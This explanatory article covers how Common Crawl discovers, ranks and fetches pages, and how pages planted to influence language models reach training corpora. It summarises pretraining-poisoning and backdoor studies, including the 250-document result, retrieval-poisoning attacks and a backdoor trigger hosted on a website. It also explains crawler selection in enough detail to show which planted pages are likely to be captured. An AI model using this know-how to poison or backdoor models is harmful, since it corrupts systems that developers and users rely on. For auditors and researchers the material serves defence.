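# How web crawlers find and capture planted pages for language-model training data

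## What has to happen before a web page becomes training data

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, they use much smaller sets of chosen examples to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Much of the pretraining text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. Someone who wants to influence a future model can therefore use a planted page, which is a page published or altered to get its text into a model's training data. Whether the text gets there depends on systems that the publisher does not run.

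The process starts with a crawler, a program that automatically fetches web pages and collects the links on them to find more addresses (URLs) to fetch. AI companies run their own crawlers, and many developers also rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives away its archives. About once a month, Common Crawl releases a snapshot, a dated batch that typically holds more than two billion pages. The February 2025 snapshot, listed on Common Crawl's *News Crawl* page, contains 2.6 billion pages (402 TiB uncompressed) that the organisation's crawler, CCBot, fetched between 6 and 20 February.

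Developers do not train models on raw snapshots. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the Google paper that introduced an early web corpus called C4, reported that most of Common Crawl's extracted text was gibberish or boilerplate such as menus, error messages and duplicates. Developers therefore turn snapshots into training corpora through curation, which means extracting, filtering and deduplicating the text.

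Nearly all of the best-documented corpora start from Common Crawl. C4 comes from a single snapshot, taken in April 2019. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, draws on almost 100 snapshots, according to *FineWeb2* (2025). DCLM begins with everything Common Crawl collected before 2023, a pool that *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) puts at 240 trillion tokens. Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open model Olmo 3, uses 104 snapshots up to the end of 2024, and the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that 76.1% of the tokens in the final training mix come from Common Crawl. The share is higher when counted in documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) gives 97% for the pool from which Dolma 3 draws, and 100% for DCLM and FineWeb.

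Companies have trained commercial models on the archive too. Common Crawl's overview attributes more than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens to filtered versions of its data, and cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study that found such data in at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023. CCBot therefore has to fetch a page before any of the several corpora built from the archive can include it. It is less certain how far this applies to today's largest commercial models, because Graf and colleagues caution that the major AI companies' crawlers may differ in scope, frequency and filtering.

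### The chain of conditions

A page has to meet seven conditions between publication and training. The table uses Common Crawl as an example. Common Crawl's CrawlDb is an internal list of known URLs, with a score and fetch history for each. The fetch list contains the URLs selected from the CrawlDb for one crawl. The chances in the third column are invented, only to show the arithmetic.

| Condition | How a page fails it | Invented chance, given the row above | Running product |
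|---|---|---|---|
| Known: the CrawlDb contains the URL | Nothing has led the crawler to the URL | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Selected: the URL enters the fetch list | Other URLs fill the list | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Permitted: the site's rules allow the fetch | The site's robots.txt file excludes the crawler | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Fetched: the server returns the page | An error, a timeout or a firewall stops the request | 0.90 | 0.144 |
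| Stored: the snapshot contains the page | The response never reaches the published archive | 0.95 | 0.137 |
| Kept: the text survives curation | A filter or a deduplication step removes it | 0.10 | 0.0137 |
| Used: a developer trains on a corpus from this snapshot | The developer chooses other snapshots | 0.50 | 0.0068 |

Each condition presupposes the ones above it, so the chance of meeting all seven is a product of conditional probabilities (the vertical bar reads "given"):

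P(inclusion) = P(known) × P(selected | known) × P(permitted | selected) × P(fetched | permitted) × P(stored | fetched) × P(kept | stored) × P(used | kept)

With the invented numbers, the result is 0.00684, or about seven pages in a thousand. The first five factors give a nearly 14% chance of capture, so a page in the snapshot has only a one in twenty chance of reaching the model. If any factor is zero, the product is zero.

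The average of seven in a thousand can mislead when the same conditions affect many pages. If all thousand are on one site and its robots.txt excludes CCBot, none of them gets in. Captures in different months are also likely to be correlated, because a page that is unknown in January may well be unknown in December, and a site's rules tend to stay the same. If twelve monthly snapshots were independent, each with the 13.7% chance of capture from the table, there would be an 83% chance that at least one contained the page. If the first and third conditions instead hold or fail for the whole year and only the other three vary from month to month, the chance drops to about 40%. These numbers are also invented, but the gap comes from the dependence between months, which is a reason to distrust any estimate that simply multiplies one month's rate.

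Graf and colleagues use a similar but shorter product for text that an outsider adds to other people's pages. They multiply the chance that a page accepts the text, the chance that the text appears in the crawler's extracted output, and the chance that it passes the filters. Because they sampled their pages from a Common Crawl snapshot, their rate, a small fraction of one percent, applies only to pages that had already been discovered and selected.

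### Discovery, capture and inclusion

When people say that a crawler has "found" a page, they may mean discovery, capture or inclusion. Discovery adds the page's URL to the CrawlDb. A capture is one successful fetch of the page, stored in a snapshot. Inclusion means that the page's text is in the finished training corpus. Some pages are discovered but never captured, or captured but never included.

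A crawler can know about a page without ever fetching it. Common Crawl extracts crawl candidates from its crawl database and distributes them to its servers, as described in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so presence in the database only makes a URL eligible. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), a paper from the Common Crawl Foundation, models each crawl as a partial sample in which some live URLs go unfetched but remain available for later crawls. Because snapshots include the links found on captured pages, an unfetched URL can appear in Common Crawl's link data even though no snapshot holds the page itself. According to the same paper, no later filter can recover a URL that the crawler never fetched.

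Most captured pages are removed during curation. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first language model, reports how many documents from one snapshot of 2.30 billion remained after each stage of filtering. The language filter alone left 19.2 million, and further filters and deduplication reduced that to 1.87 million, or 0.08% of the original. This process removes even excellent English pages, which another corpus might keep. FineWeb kept only documents that its language classifier rated as English, about 40% of the total, and FineWeb2 started from the 60% that FineWeb had left out. The same captured page can therefore be missing from one corpus and present in another, so any claim that a page was included needs to name the corpus.

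The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion documents, cut them to 38.8 billion with filters, and then to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates. The 104 snapshots contain many repeat captures of the same pages, and exact copies made up 67% of the documents left after filtering. When five captures of one page are reduced to one, four documents disappear but the text stays, so the 4% of documents that remained is not a page's chance of survival. The final mix drew on only 3.15 billion of the remaining web documents, because the team weighted its selection by topic and quality, so a text that survived every filter could still be left out of training.

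In the third case, a page's text appears only after JavaScript runs. Many sites send the browser a nearly empty page and a script that loads the content. Graf and colleagues explain that Common Crawl stores the HTML as the server returns it, before any script runs. A crawler that drives a full browser would store the finished page. When they checked automated advertisements in Common Crawl's files, they found the empty containers and the scripts but no advertising text. A search for the URL of such a page would show a successful capture even though the text visitors see is missing. The C4 team found signs of this in 2019, when many of its scraped pages contained a warning that JavaScript should be enabled. The team removed every line containing the word "Javascript" and kept the rest of the page. It also discarded pages with fewer than five sentences, so a capture with little besides such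 a warning would have been dropped entirely. Anyone auditing a corpus for a planted text has to search for the text itself, because a URL in the list doesn't show that the page's text was captured.

### Why the number of captured pages matters

Earlier research on poisoning (the deliberate corruption of training data) assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of a corpus, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, attacks become harder as corpora grow, and a handful of planted pages among billions would seem harmless. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

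They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. The documents were meant to implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In this case, a certain phrase should make the model produce gibberish. To separate the effects of model size and data, the researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 configurations from three random starts, for a total of 72 models.

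A hundred documents failed to implant the backdoor reliably in any of the four model sizes, but 250 worked in all of them. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 over the model's normal output as a clear sign of gibberish, and the poisoned models ended above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% in the smallest, yet the larger model's extra clean text gave no visible protection. The number of documents needed was near-constant rather than constant, as the outcomes were not identical across sizes. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, published curves showing that with 250 documents the smallest model picked up the behaviour latest and most weakly. With 500, the curves for all four sizes largely overlap.

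The team also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The same was true of fine-tuning, the later training on chosen examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

It is debatable how far this result applies to real models. Thirteen billion parameters is small by commercial standards, and gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to implant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviours. Later work suggests that the number of poisoned examples can still determine whether an attack succeeds, but that more may be needed. *SilentCall* (2026) used fine-tuning to implant a more complicated behaviour. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned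 examples, and success became common only from about 1,000.

Souly and colleagues also did not settle whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training, and noted that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Later evidence is mixed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors from pretraining survived clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, mainly when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus. That share is hundreds of times larger than the one that was enough in the 13-billion-parameter model. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another and found that instruction tuning weakened it, more so in bigger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept under 15%. The behaviours differ too much for one result to refute the other, and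 both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

For anyone interested in crawling, the larger limitation is that the experimenters put the poisoned documents in the training data themselves. Their figure of 250 counts only documents that are already in the training data. At the invented odds in the table, publishing 250 pages would leave fewer than two in the corpus. Anthropic similarly argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text included at all. The experiments do show that a small percentage of planted text is not necessarily safe. A developer who learns that planted text makes up a millionth of a corpus still needs to know how many documents that is, which depends first on how many pages the crawler captured.

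### Live search is a separate route

Many chatbots can also search the web while they answer. The system fetches a few pages and places their text in the prompt with the user's question, without changing the model's parameters. A page can reach the model this way soon after publication, without a snapshot, curation or training run, but it stops influencing new answers once the search no longer returns it. Text absorbed in training stays in that model even if the page later changes or disappears.

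An attacker can exploit either route. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports the 250-document result alongside an attack on systems that retrieve documents when a user asks a question. That attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question. The two counts are not comparable, because the five documents only had to be retrieved, and only for their target question. An attacker could also combine the routes. Anthropic describes the possibility that somebody puts the trigger for an existing backdoor on a website, so that the model breaks down when it retrieves the page.

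*What is CCBot?*, an entry in Known Agents' commercial directory of crawlers, lists CCBot as a collector of training data that affects visibility in AI chat and search "not directly". So when a chatbot repeats a claim from a page published last week, the claim more likely came from live search than from training data. A test of whether a page was included in training data therefore has to run with search switched off.

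## How Common Crawl finds pages and ranks the sites they sit on

A page can enter a snapshot only if its URL is in the CrawlDb, and Common Crawl adds only a sample of the URLs it comes across. In the lecture slides *Common Crawl*, Sebastian Nagel (2023), one of the foundation's engineers, reports that an average monthly crawl at the time captured 3 billion pages, which contained more than 500 billion links to over 25 billion different URLs. A sitemap, the file in which a site lists its own pages, could add up to 2.5 billion more URLs from a single site. CCBot can fetch only a small part of these, so Common Crawl has to limit which URLs it adds to the CrawlDb, and it chooses them mainly by ranking sites.

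### Three sources of new URLs

CCBot is a modified version of Apache Nutch, an open-source crawler. By default, Nutch adds the links from every page it fetches to the CrawlDb. Common Crawl skips this step and instead adds URLs from three sources before each crawl.

Common Crawl takes about 4 billion URLs from links on pages captured in the preceding crawl. Those pages link to more than 25 billion URLs, so fewer than one in six is sampled, and a link from a captured page can lead to discovery but is far from guaranteeing it.

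Links from the last crawl can be weeks old. To find fresher ones, Common Crawl runs a small side crawl right before the main one. It fetches the homepages of 40 million hosts and domains, extracts their links, and fetches the highest-priority ones, continuing this way for nine rounds within a day. The side crawl stays fairly close to the homepages and contributes about 1.5 billion URLs.

Another 4 billion or so URLs come from 20 million sitemaps, an average of 200 each. A sitemap can reveal a page that no other page links to. According to Nagel's slides, Common Crawl always samples the sitemaps or homepages of top-ranking domains, but only sometimes samples those of lower-ranking ones. A site's rank therefore affects both whether the crawler discovers its pages and how many it may take.

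The three volumes add up to 9.5 billion URLs, though the sources can overlap. They date from a time when snapshots were larger, so the current volumes may be smaller. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reported 2.14 billion pages. About 0.7 billion of them, roughly a third, had URLs that CCBot had never visited before. The share was 23% in June, based on figures in *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Foppiano, Paris and Çelikkanat, 2026).

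Nagel (2022) explained in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, that Common Crawl also uses a random factor alongside the ranking signals when it adds new URLs to the CrawlDb. It deletes URLs that it has not observed for 13 months. A page's URL can therefore be added and later deleted even if the page never changes.

Besides the billions of URLs from the three main sources, staff sometimes add far smaller numbers by other means. Volunteers in the Web Languages project suggest sites in particular languages for the seed crawl, and in 2025 Common Crawl asked native speakers to check the quality of those links. For the July 2026 crawl, staff added URLs of llms.txt files, in which some sites provide text for language models. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports that the crawler tried 6.56 million of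 these URLs, mostly on randomly sampled hosts that it had recently fetched without problems, and obtained 584,107 documents.

Outsiders cannot check what the CrawlDb contains. In *Mixture of questions* (Stegrell, 2023), Nagel told a student that it was not public. He added that the public URL index holds most of the information, but that the CrawlDb also includes URLs that the crawler never tried, that robots.txt excluded, or whose host names failed to resolve. If a suspicious page is missing from the index, an investigator cannot tell whether Common Crawl never found its URL or found it but did not capture the page.

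### Harmonic centrality

Common Crawl ranks sites using a web graph, a map in which each node is a site and each edge means that one site links to another. It publishes one graph of hosts (such as blog.example.com) and one of registered domains (such as example.com). The measure it uses for ranking is harmonic centrality:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y,x), summed over all other sites y

Here d(y,x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from site y to site x. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to x's score, a site two steps away adds ½, and a site three steps away adds ⅓. A site with no path to x adds nothing.

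In a hypothetical web of 1,012 sites, a thousand ordinary sites and one new site, A, each link to a hub, such as a popular directory, and the hub links back to each of them. The remaining ten sites all link to one another but have no links to or from the rest of the web.

Site A gets 1 point from the hub and ½ from each of the thousand ordinary sites, so its harmonic centrality is 1 + 500 = 501. Each site in the cluster gets 1 point from each of its nine neighbours, for a total of 9.

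PageRank, the measure that made Google's search engine famous, works differently. Each site divides its own score equally among the sites it links to. In the usual version, every site also receives a small fixed amount:

PR(x) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ PR(y)/L(y), summed over the sites y that link to x

L(y) is the number of sites that y links to, and the average score is 1. Solving these equations for the toy web gives the following result.

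| Site | Harmonic centrality | PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| The hub | 1,001 | 460 |
| Site A | 501 | 0.54 |
| Each site in the closed cluster | 9 | 1.00 |

PageRank puts the closed cluster above site A. The hub splits its high score 1,001 ways, while the ten cluster sites pass their scores to one another and lose none to the outside. Harmonic centrality counts each site only once, at its shortest distance, so ten sites that no other site links to can each score at most 9, however densely they link to each other.

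The example favours harmonic centrality because the hub has so many outgoing links. If the hub linked to site A and only 99 others, site A's PageRank would be about 4, well above the cluster's. PageRank sometimes rewards closed clusters, but they can gain less from harmonic centrality.

The difference matters more at the scale of the real web. Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026) describes a core of 30.0 million domains, each reachable from every other by following links. If these domains were four steps from a given site on average (an invented figure), the site would score at least 7.5 million. A closed cluster would need about 7.5 million domains, all linking directly to each other, to match that score.

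Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the same reason for preferring harmonic centrality to PageRank, that artificial links affect it less. Nagel's slides cite a 2013 talk by the computer scientist Paolo Boldi in support. Neither source tests this claim on crawl data, so the argument rests on how the formulas work. Harmonic centrality also depends only on links, not on what a site publishes.

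The direction of the links is somewhat unclear. The statistics page writes the formula with distances from the site to all the others, and Common Crawl's blog has described a high-scoring domain as one that can reach many other domains in few steps. Taken literally, that definition would give a site a higher score for linking to popular sites, and a score of zero if it had no outgoing links. Such a measure would be easy to manipulate. The version above, which counts paths leading to the site, fits the claim of spam resistance much better.

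Well-known sites also rank differently depending on the measure. In the graph from the summer of 2022, Stanford University's domain ranked 78th by harmonic centrality and 337th by PageRank, and Brigham Young University's ranked 394th and 2,736th. All 26 of the .edu domains in Nagel's list ranked higher by harmonic centrality than by PageRank, but he chose the list by harmonic centrality, which biases the comparison in its favor.

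### A budget for each domain

In October 2024, Nagel described the method as a stratified sample in reply to a question from Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*. Stratified sampling divides a population into groups (strata) and draws a separate sample from each. Common Crawl's strata are registered domains, and a domain's harmonic centrality rank sets the size of its sample.

The crawler first works out which domain a host belongs to. In news.example.co.uk, the registered domain is example.co.uk, because co.uk is a suffix under which many unrelated people register names. The crawler looks this up in the Public Suffix List, a shared catalogue of such suffixes. Without it, every site under co.uk could share one budget.

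Nagel's slides give the limits for 2022:

| Limit | Top-ranked domains | Domains ranked below 64 million or not yet seen |
|---|---|---|
| URLs per domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| URLs per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains | 500,000 | 6 |

Between the two extremes, the limits follow what Nagel calls a log distribution, but he does not give the formula. If plotting limit against rank on logarithmic scales gives a straight line, a domain ranked one millionth would have a limit of about 11,000 URLs. That is only a rough guide, but it shows how quickly the limits could fall outside the top ranks.

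These numbers are upper limits, and a domain may get much less. Each host has a limit of 150,000, so a top-ranked domain would have to spread its pages over at least 234 hosts to fill its budget of 35 million. CCBot also waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, which allows fewer than 242,000 requests per host over a 14-day crawl. Nagel explained in 2022 that there was no point in keeping more URLs from large sites than the crawler could fetch.

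A high rank does not guarantee that the crawler will capture any particular page. Blogspot.com ranked 24th in a 2021 graph and had 5.2 million known subdomains, many of them separate blogs. Under the 2022 limit of 500,000 subdomains, fewer than one in ten could be included in the sample. Common Crawl notes on its statistics site that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in snapshots, because CCBot obeys robots.txt and is designed not to overload servers.

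A limit of 1,000 URLs hardly constrains a personal site with 50 pages, but such a site has difficulty getting into the sample at all. According to a reply in the mailing-list thread *New to Common Crawl*, low-ranking domains have a low probability of inclusion. The sampling is meant to imitate a person who surfs the web at random and only occasionally lands on a parked domain, which is registered but unused. The writer guessed that about half of the 300 million registered domains were parked.

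The budget limits how much text one obscure domain can contribute, but a few planted pages can still get through. This matters because the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents. It is also an open question whether Common Crawl's budgets produce a good sample of the web. A participant in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* pointed out that the method involves choices about which sites and pages are important, and wished for independent measurements of those choices.

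### Why ranks lag behind events

Common Crawl builds each web graph from three monthly crawls and, according to Nagel's slides, uses it to guide the next three. A domain's crawl budget in a given month therefore depends on links the crawler found months earlier.

Suppose a popular site first links to a new domain in January, and the January crawl captures the link. The link enters the January–March graph, which guides the crawls from April to June. Until April, the new domain has the smallest budget because the graph in use does not include it. If the popular site deletes the link in February, the January–March graph still includes it, and the domain can keep its improved rank until June.

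The published graphs don't show how recent a link is. Nagel confirmed in a reply to Baranawal (2021), in *Time aware web-graphs*, that a three-crawl graph does not mark which of the crawls found a given node or edge. A link that lasted a few days counts as much as one that was there throughout. A corpus builder who uses the ranks as a sign of quality is relying on past links, which may have little to do with what the site publishes now.

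The delay may now be shorter. In 2026 Common Crawl has released a new graph every month, each covering the latest three crawls. It published the May–July graph on 28 July, three days after the July crawl ended and ten days before the August crawl began. Nagel told Stegrell in 2023 that the crawler used ranks from the latest available graphs. If it now loads new ranks every month, a link captured in July could influence selection in August. Common Crawl does not specify in its 2026 announcements how often the crawler loads new ranks.

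Crawling and ranking also affect each other. The graph contains only the links that CCBot saw on pages it captured. When a site's robots.txt blocks the crawler, the links on its pages also disappear from the graph, as Nagel notes in his slides. Other sites can lose rank as a result, even though they have changed nothing and still allow the crawler in.

### Earlier methods and the spam cluster of 2017

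Common Crawl has used harmonic centrality only since 2017. From 2008 to 2012 it ran its own crawler, which calculated PageRank. After switching to Nutch, it relied on blekko, a web search engine that donated rankings and metadata for 140 million websites and 22 billion pages between 2013 and 2015. The crawler mostly fetched URLs from donated lists, and Nagel (2016) explained in *how complete is CommonCrawl?* that it did not follow links directly, to avoid duplicates and spam. Christian Buck, a user of the data, complained in *Crawling Strategy of newer Crawls* (2015) that the blekko-based crawls seemed strongly biased towards English. Later donations, of up to 400 million URLs, were too small to keep the crawler supplied. In 2017 Common Crawl released its first in-house graph, with 385 million hosts and 2.5 billion edges.

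Once the crawler chose its own links, it was exposed to the spam that blekko had helped it avoid. In October 2017 it captured 56 million pages, or 1.5% of that month's crawl, from 70,000 domains in a single spam cluster. The links on those pages showed that the full cluster had 320,000 domains and 2.5 billion subdomains, an average of nearly 8,000 subdomains per domain.

Nagel accepts in the slides that spam is part of the web and that some of it will end up in the data. The immediate problem was the extra work created by each new subdomain, because the crawler has to look up a network address and fetch a robots.txt file before it can request any pages. Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains it crawls per domain and by trying to detect and block the worst spam clusters.

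The limit on URLs would not have been enough, because the cluster yielded an average of 800 pages per domain and even the lowest-ranked domains were allowed 1,000 in 2022. A limit of six subdomains would have reduced the 2.5 billion known subdomains to fewer than 2 million. That would have greatly reduced the work of crawling the cluster but might not have kept its text out of the snapshot, so Common Crawl also needed a way to recognise spam domains.

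Spam clusters change quickly, which leaves almost no labelled examples for training a classifier. Nagel found that simple rules worked with little supervision. The rules flag domains whose number of outgoing links or subdomains is out of proportion to their centrality. An obscure domain with hundreds of thousands of subdomains is suspicious, although a famous blogging platform can be expected to have millions.

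One version multiplies the domain's rank by its number of known subdomains. Rank 1 is the best, so an obscure domain with many subdomains can have a very large product. In the graph for June, July and September 2021, the domain at the top of the suspect list ranked about 33.8 millionth and had 993,576 subdomains. Its product was about 270,000 times that of blogspot.com, which had five times as many subdomains but ranked 24th. Once staff have identified a few sites in a cluster, they can find others by looking for a group of sites that link heavily to one another.

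The crawler excludes around 350,000 known spam domains, according to a reply in *New to Common Crawl*. None of these sources reports how many spam domains the rules miss or how many legitimate ones they block. The rules target link spam, so they would not detect a planted page on a site with ordinary links and a normal number of subdomains.

### What has changed by 2026

In his October 2024 reply to Allison, Nagel wrote that the approach was still the same apart from minor changes in weights and thresholds. The exact limits from 2022 may therefore be out of date, but they should still work the same way.

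Common Crawl's announcements for its April, June, July and August 2026 crawls mention no changes to URL selection. *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a corrected file header. The improvements and changes listed in *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) concern record identifiers, the format of the URL index and new statistics on network protocols. *Discovery Curves, Core Persistence, and Shell Dynamics in Longitudinal Web Crawls*, a paper from July 2026, still describes selection in terms of host budgets, centrality thresholds and cutoffs for deleting URLs. This is good evidence that the basic method remains in place, although Common Crawl could adjust a threshold without announcing it.

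Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs February, March, and April 2026* (2026) reported 9.4 billion edges between hosts. The May–July graph had 3.7 billion, a drop of about 60%, although the number of hosts fell by only 11%.

| Crawls in the graph | Hosts (millions) | Edges between hosts (billions) | Edges between domains (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | 481.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
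| November 2025–January 2026 | 279.4 | 13.4 | 6.1 |
| February–April 2026 | 269.0 | 9.4 | 4.8 |
| April–June 2026 | 247.3 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| May–July 2026 | 240.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| June–August 2026 | 235.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

In the longer series on Common Crawl's blog, the number of edges quadrupled between mid-2025 and the winter, then returned to near its earlier level by mid-2026. This makes the fall look less like a collapse. The high winter figures need explaining as much as the fall does, and the announcements give no reason for either.

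Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs April, May, and June 2026* (2026) reports 6.3 billion edges between hosts. The next graph replaced the April crawl with July's, kept May and June, and had 2.6 billion fewer edges. Page counts cannot explain the drop, since the April snapshot had 2.19 billion pages and the July snapshot had 2.14 billion. If Common Crawl built both graphs in the same way, at least 2.6 billion edges must have appeared in the April crawl but not in the May or June crawls. The domain-level graph also shrank, by 1.1 billion edges.

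Volatile spam clusters could explain so many short-lived links, but so could a change in which pages the crawler sampled or how Common Crawl extracted links. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

They also don't show that the ranking of sites changed much. Harmonic centrality depends on shortest paths, so removing a link doesn't change the distance between two sites if another path is just as short. The core of hosts that can all reach one another shrank by only 7%, from 38.7 million to 36.1 million. Some domains may still have moved up or down enough to get a different budget. Common Crawl publishes the ranks with each graph, and its *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) describes a lookup tool, available on its statistics site since March 2026, that tracks a domain's rank over time. Researchers can use these to check whether a particular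 domain's rank shifted during these months.

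## Which known pages Common Crawl fetches, and when it returns

The CrawlDb contains far more URLs than CCBot can fetch in a month. According to Nagel's slides, it held 25 billion URLs in early 2023, and about 4 billion of them went onto the fetch list for one crawl. Common Crawl chooses which URLs to fetch using a score based on the page's importance and what happened on earlier visits.

### How Common Crawl makes a fetch list

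For each URL, the CrawlDb records a page score, the dates when CCBot last fetched the page and last saw a link to it, the outcome of the last fetch, and the file type. The page score comes from the domain's harmonic centrality. Common Crawl passes this down to individual pages either according to how many links point to them or with OPIC, a method in which each page shares its score among the pages it links to.

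In 2022 Nagel described how the crawler gets from these records to a fetch list:

1. It calculates a "generator score" for each URL. It starts with the page score and adds a small amount for every day since the last fetch, or more if the URL is new to it. It then subtracts a small amount for every day since it last saw the URL, and a set amount if the last visit returned an error such as 404 (not found) or the code 304 (not modified).
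2. It skips every URL whose generator score is below a threshold.
3. It sorts the remaining URLs of each host and domain by score. Once a host or domain reaches its limit, the crawler skips the rest of its URLs.
4. It divides the list into segments, which CCBot fetches one after another.

Nagel gave no values for the weights or the threshold, so the numbers in this example are invented. A URL gains 1 point for each day since its last fetch, or a flat 60 points if CCBot has never fetched it. It loses 1 point for each day since CCBot last saw a link to it, and another 80 points if the page was unchanged at the last fetch. The threshold is 50.

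| | Page A: homepage of a well-ranked site | Page B: new page on an unknown domain | Page C: old page that never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page score | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Since the last fetch | +30 (30 days) | +60 (never fetched) | +90 (90 days) |
| Since the last sighting of a link | −20 (20 days) | −10 (10 days) | −20 (20 days) |
| Unchanged on the last visit | 0 | 0 | −80 |
| Generator score | 110 | 55 | 10 |
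| Result | Above the threshold | Above the threshold | Skipped |

The crawl includes Page A because of its page score, and will include it again next month if nothing changes. Nagel says that a small number of URLs enter every or almost every crawl because of their high scores.

Page B scores almost nothing on its own and passes only because it is new. The crawler would still skip it if its domain's limit were 1,000 URLs and 1,200 other URLs on the domain had higher scores. Page B loses the bonus for new pages after its first capture, so a month later it would score 15 (5 + 30 − 20) and miss that month's crawl.

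Page C has to wait, but it gains points each day it does. If CCBot keeps seeing links to it, it will score 40 next month and 70 the month after, which is enough. If all the links disappear, the points it loses for missing links cancel out the points it gains for waiting, and its score stays at 10. They cancel exactly only because of the invented weights, but under the real weights too, it is harder for a page to return to the list once nobody links to it.

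Nagel calls the selection from the CrawlDb "strictly speaking deterministic", so the same database should always produce the same list of URLs. Random sampling happens earlier, when Common Crawl adds URLs to the CrawlDb. In 2023, however, he mentioned a random factor in the timing of revisits. Both statements can be true if the crawler sets a partly random date for a page's next visit and stores it, but he did not say whether it does.

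### When CCBot returns to a page

A high generator score may not be enough to get a page fetched again if CCBot already has it. According to Apache Nutch's documentation of its page states, a successfully fetched page becomes "fetched" and is not eligible again until a set interval has passed. According to an Apache Nutch issue report, the selection step usually rejects most URLs, for reasons including "not yet time for a refetch" and a low score.

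Common Crawl varies this interval from page to page. In reply to Kim's *Question about the process of crawling* (2023), Nagel said it depends on the URL's score, the server's response, the file type, whether the content changed between earlier fetches, and a random factor. When CCBot revisits a page and the content is unchanged, it lengthens the interval, so it visits an unchanging page less and less often.

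CCBot supports conditional requests, which ask a server for a page only if it has changed since the last visit, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the page is unchanged, the server can reply with a 304 code and no content, so CCBot doesn't have to download the page again. If the server sends the whole page anyway, the crawler can compare it with the earlier version.

Identical text at different URLs has a similar effect. The crawler keeps one URL as the original, marks the others as duplicates, and waits much longer before it visits the duplicates again. In 2023 it recognised only exact duplicates, so two copies of a text that differed by a single word counted as different pages. The rule affects only future visits, and Common Crawl does not discard a capture for repeating another.

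Nagel told Kim that about 60% of captures in early 2023 were revisits. The June and August 2026 announcements imply higher shares, 77% and about 67%. Earlier crawls had therefore already reached most of the pages in a snapshot, even though the bonus favours new URLs.

Common Crawl deletes a URL from the CrawlDb after 13 months without a sighting. This doesn't affect captures in earlier snapshots, but it erases the URL's history, so the crawler will presumably treat the page as new if it later finds a link to it. According to Nutch's documentation, one reason to keep records of dead pages for a while is that the crawler would otherwise rediscover the same URLs and try them again.

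If someone plants text on an existing page and CCBot captures the page before the site's owner removes the text, the planted text remains in that snapshot. CCBot captures the corrected page only on its next visit, which could be many months away if the page had not changed in years.

### Why one month's count understates a site

*Measuring Crawled Coverage of a Website in Common Crawl* (Common Crawl, 2026) warns that counting a site's pages in the latest snapshot, a common way to check how much of the site Common Crawl holds, is misleading. Greg Lindahl, Common Crawl's chief technology officer, explains that the latest snapshot omits pages that CCBot has already fetched and that still count as fresh enough. These pages accumulate in the "fetched" state.

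Lindahl charts Common Crawl's own website as an example. The number of pages in the fetched state rises steadily towards the end of the chart, while the number that CCBot fetches in each crawl stays much lower. Common Crawl treats the number in the fetched state as its estimate of how many fresh pages it has collected from a site. Outsiders could see this estimate only recently, when Common Crawl included it in a test version of a new data product, Host Index v2.

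Even this number may be too low. Nutch's documentation lists separate states for pages that the crawler found unmodified and pages that it marked as duplicates. If Common Crawl's figure covers only the "fetched" state, it leaves out some pages whose text is in earlier snapshots. Lindahl does not say in the post how the index counts unmodified and duplicate pages.

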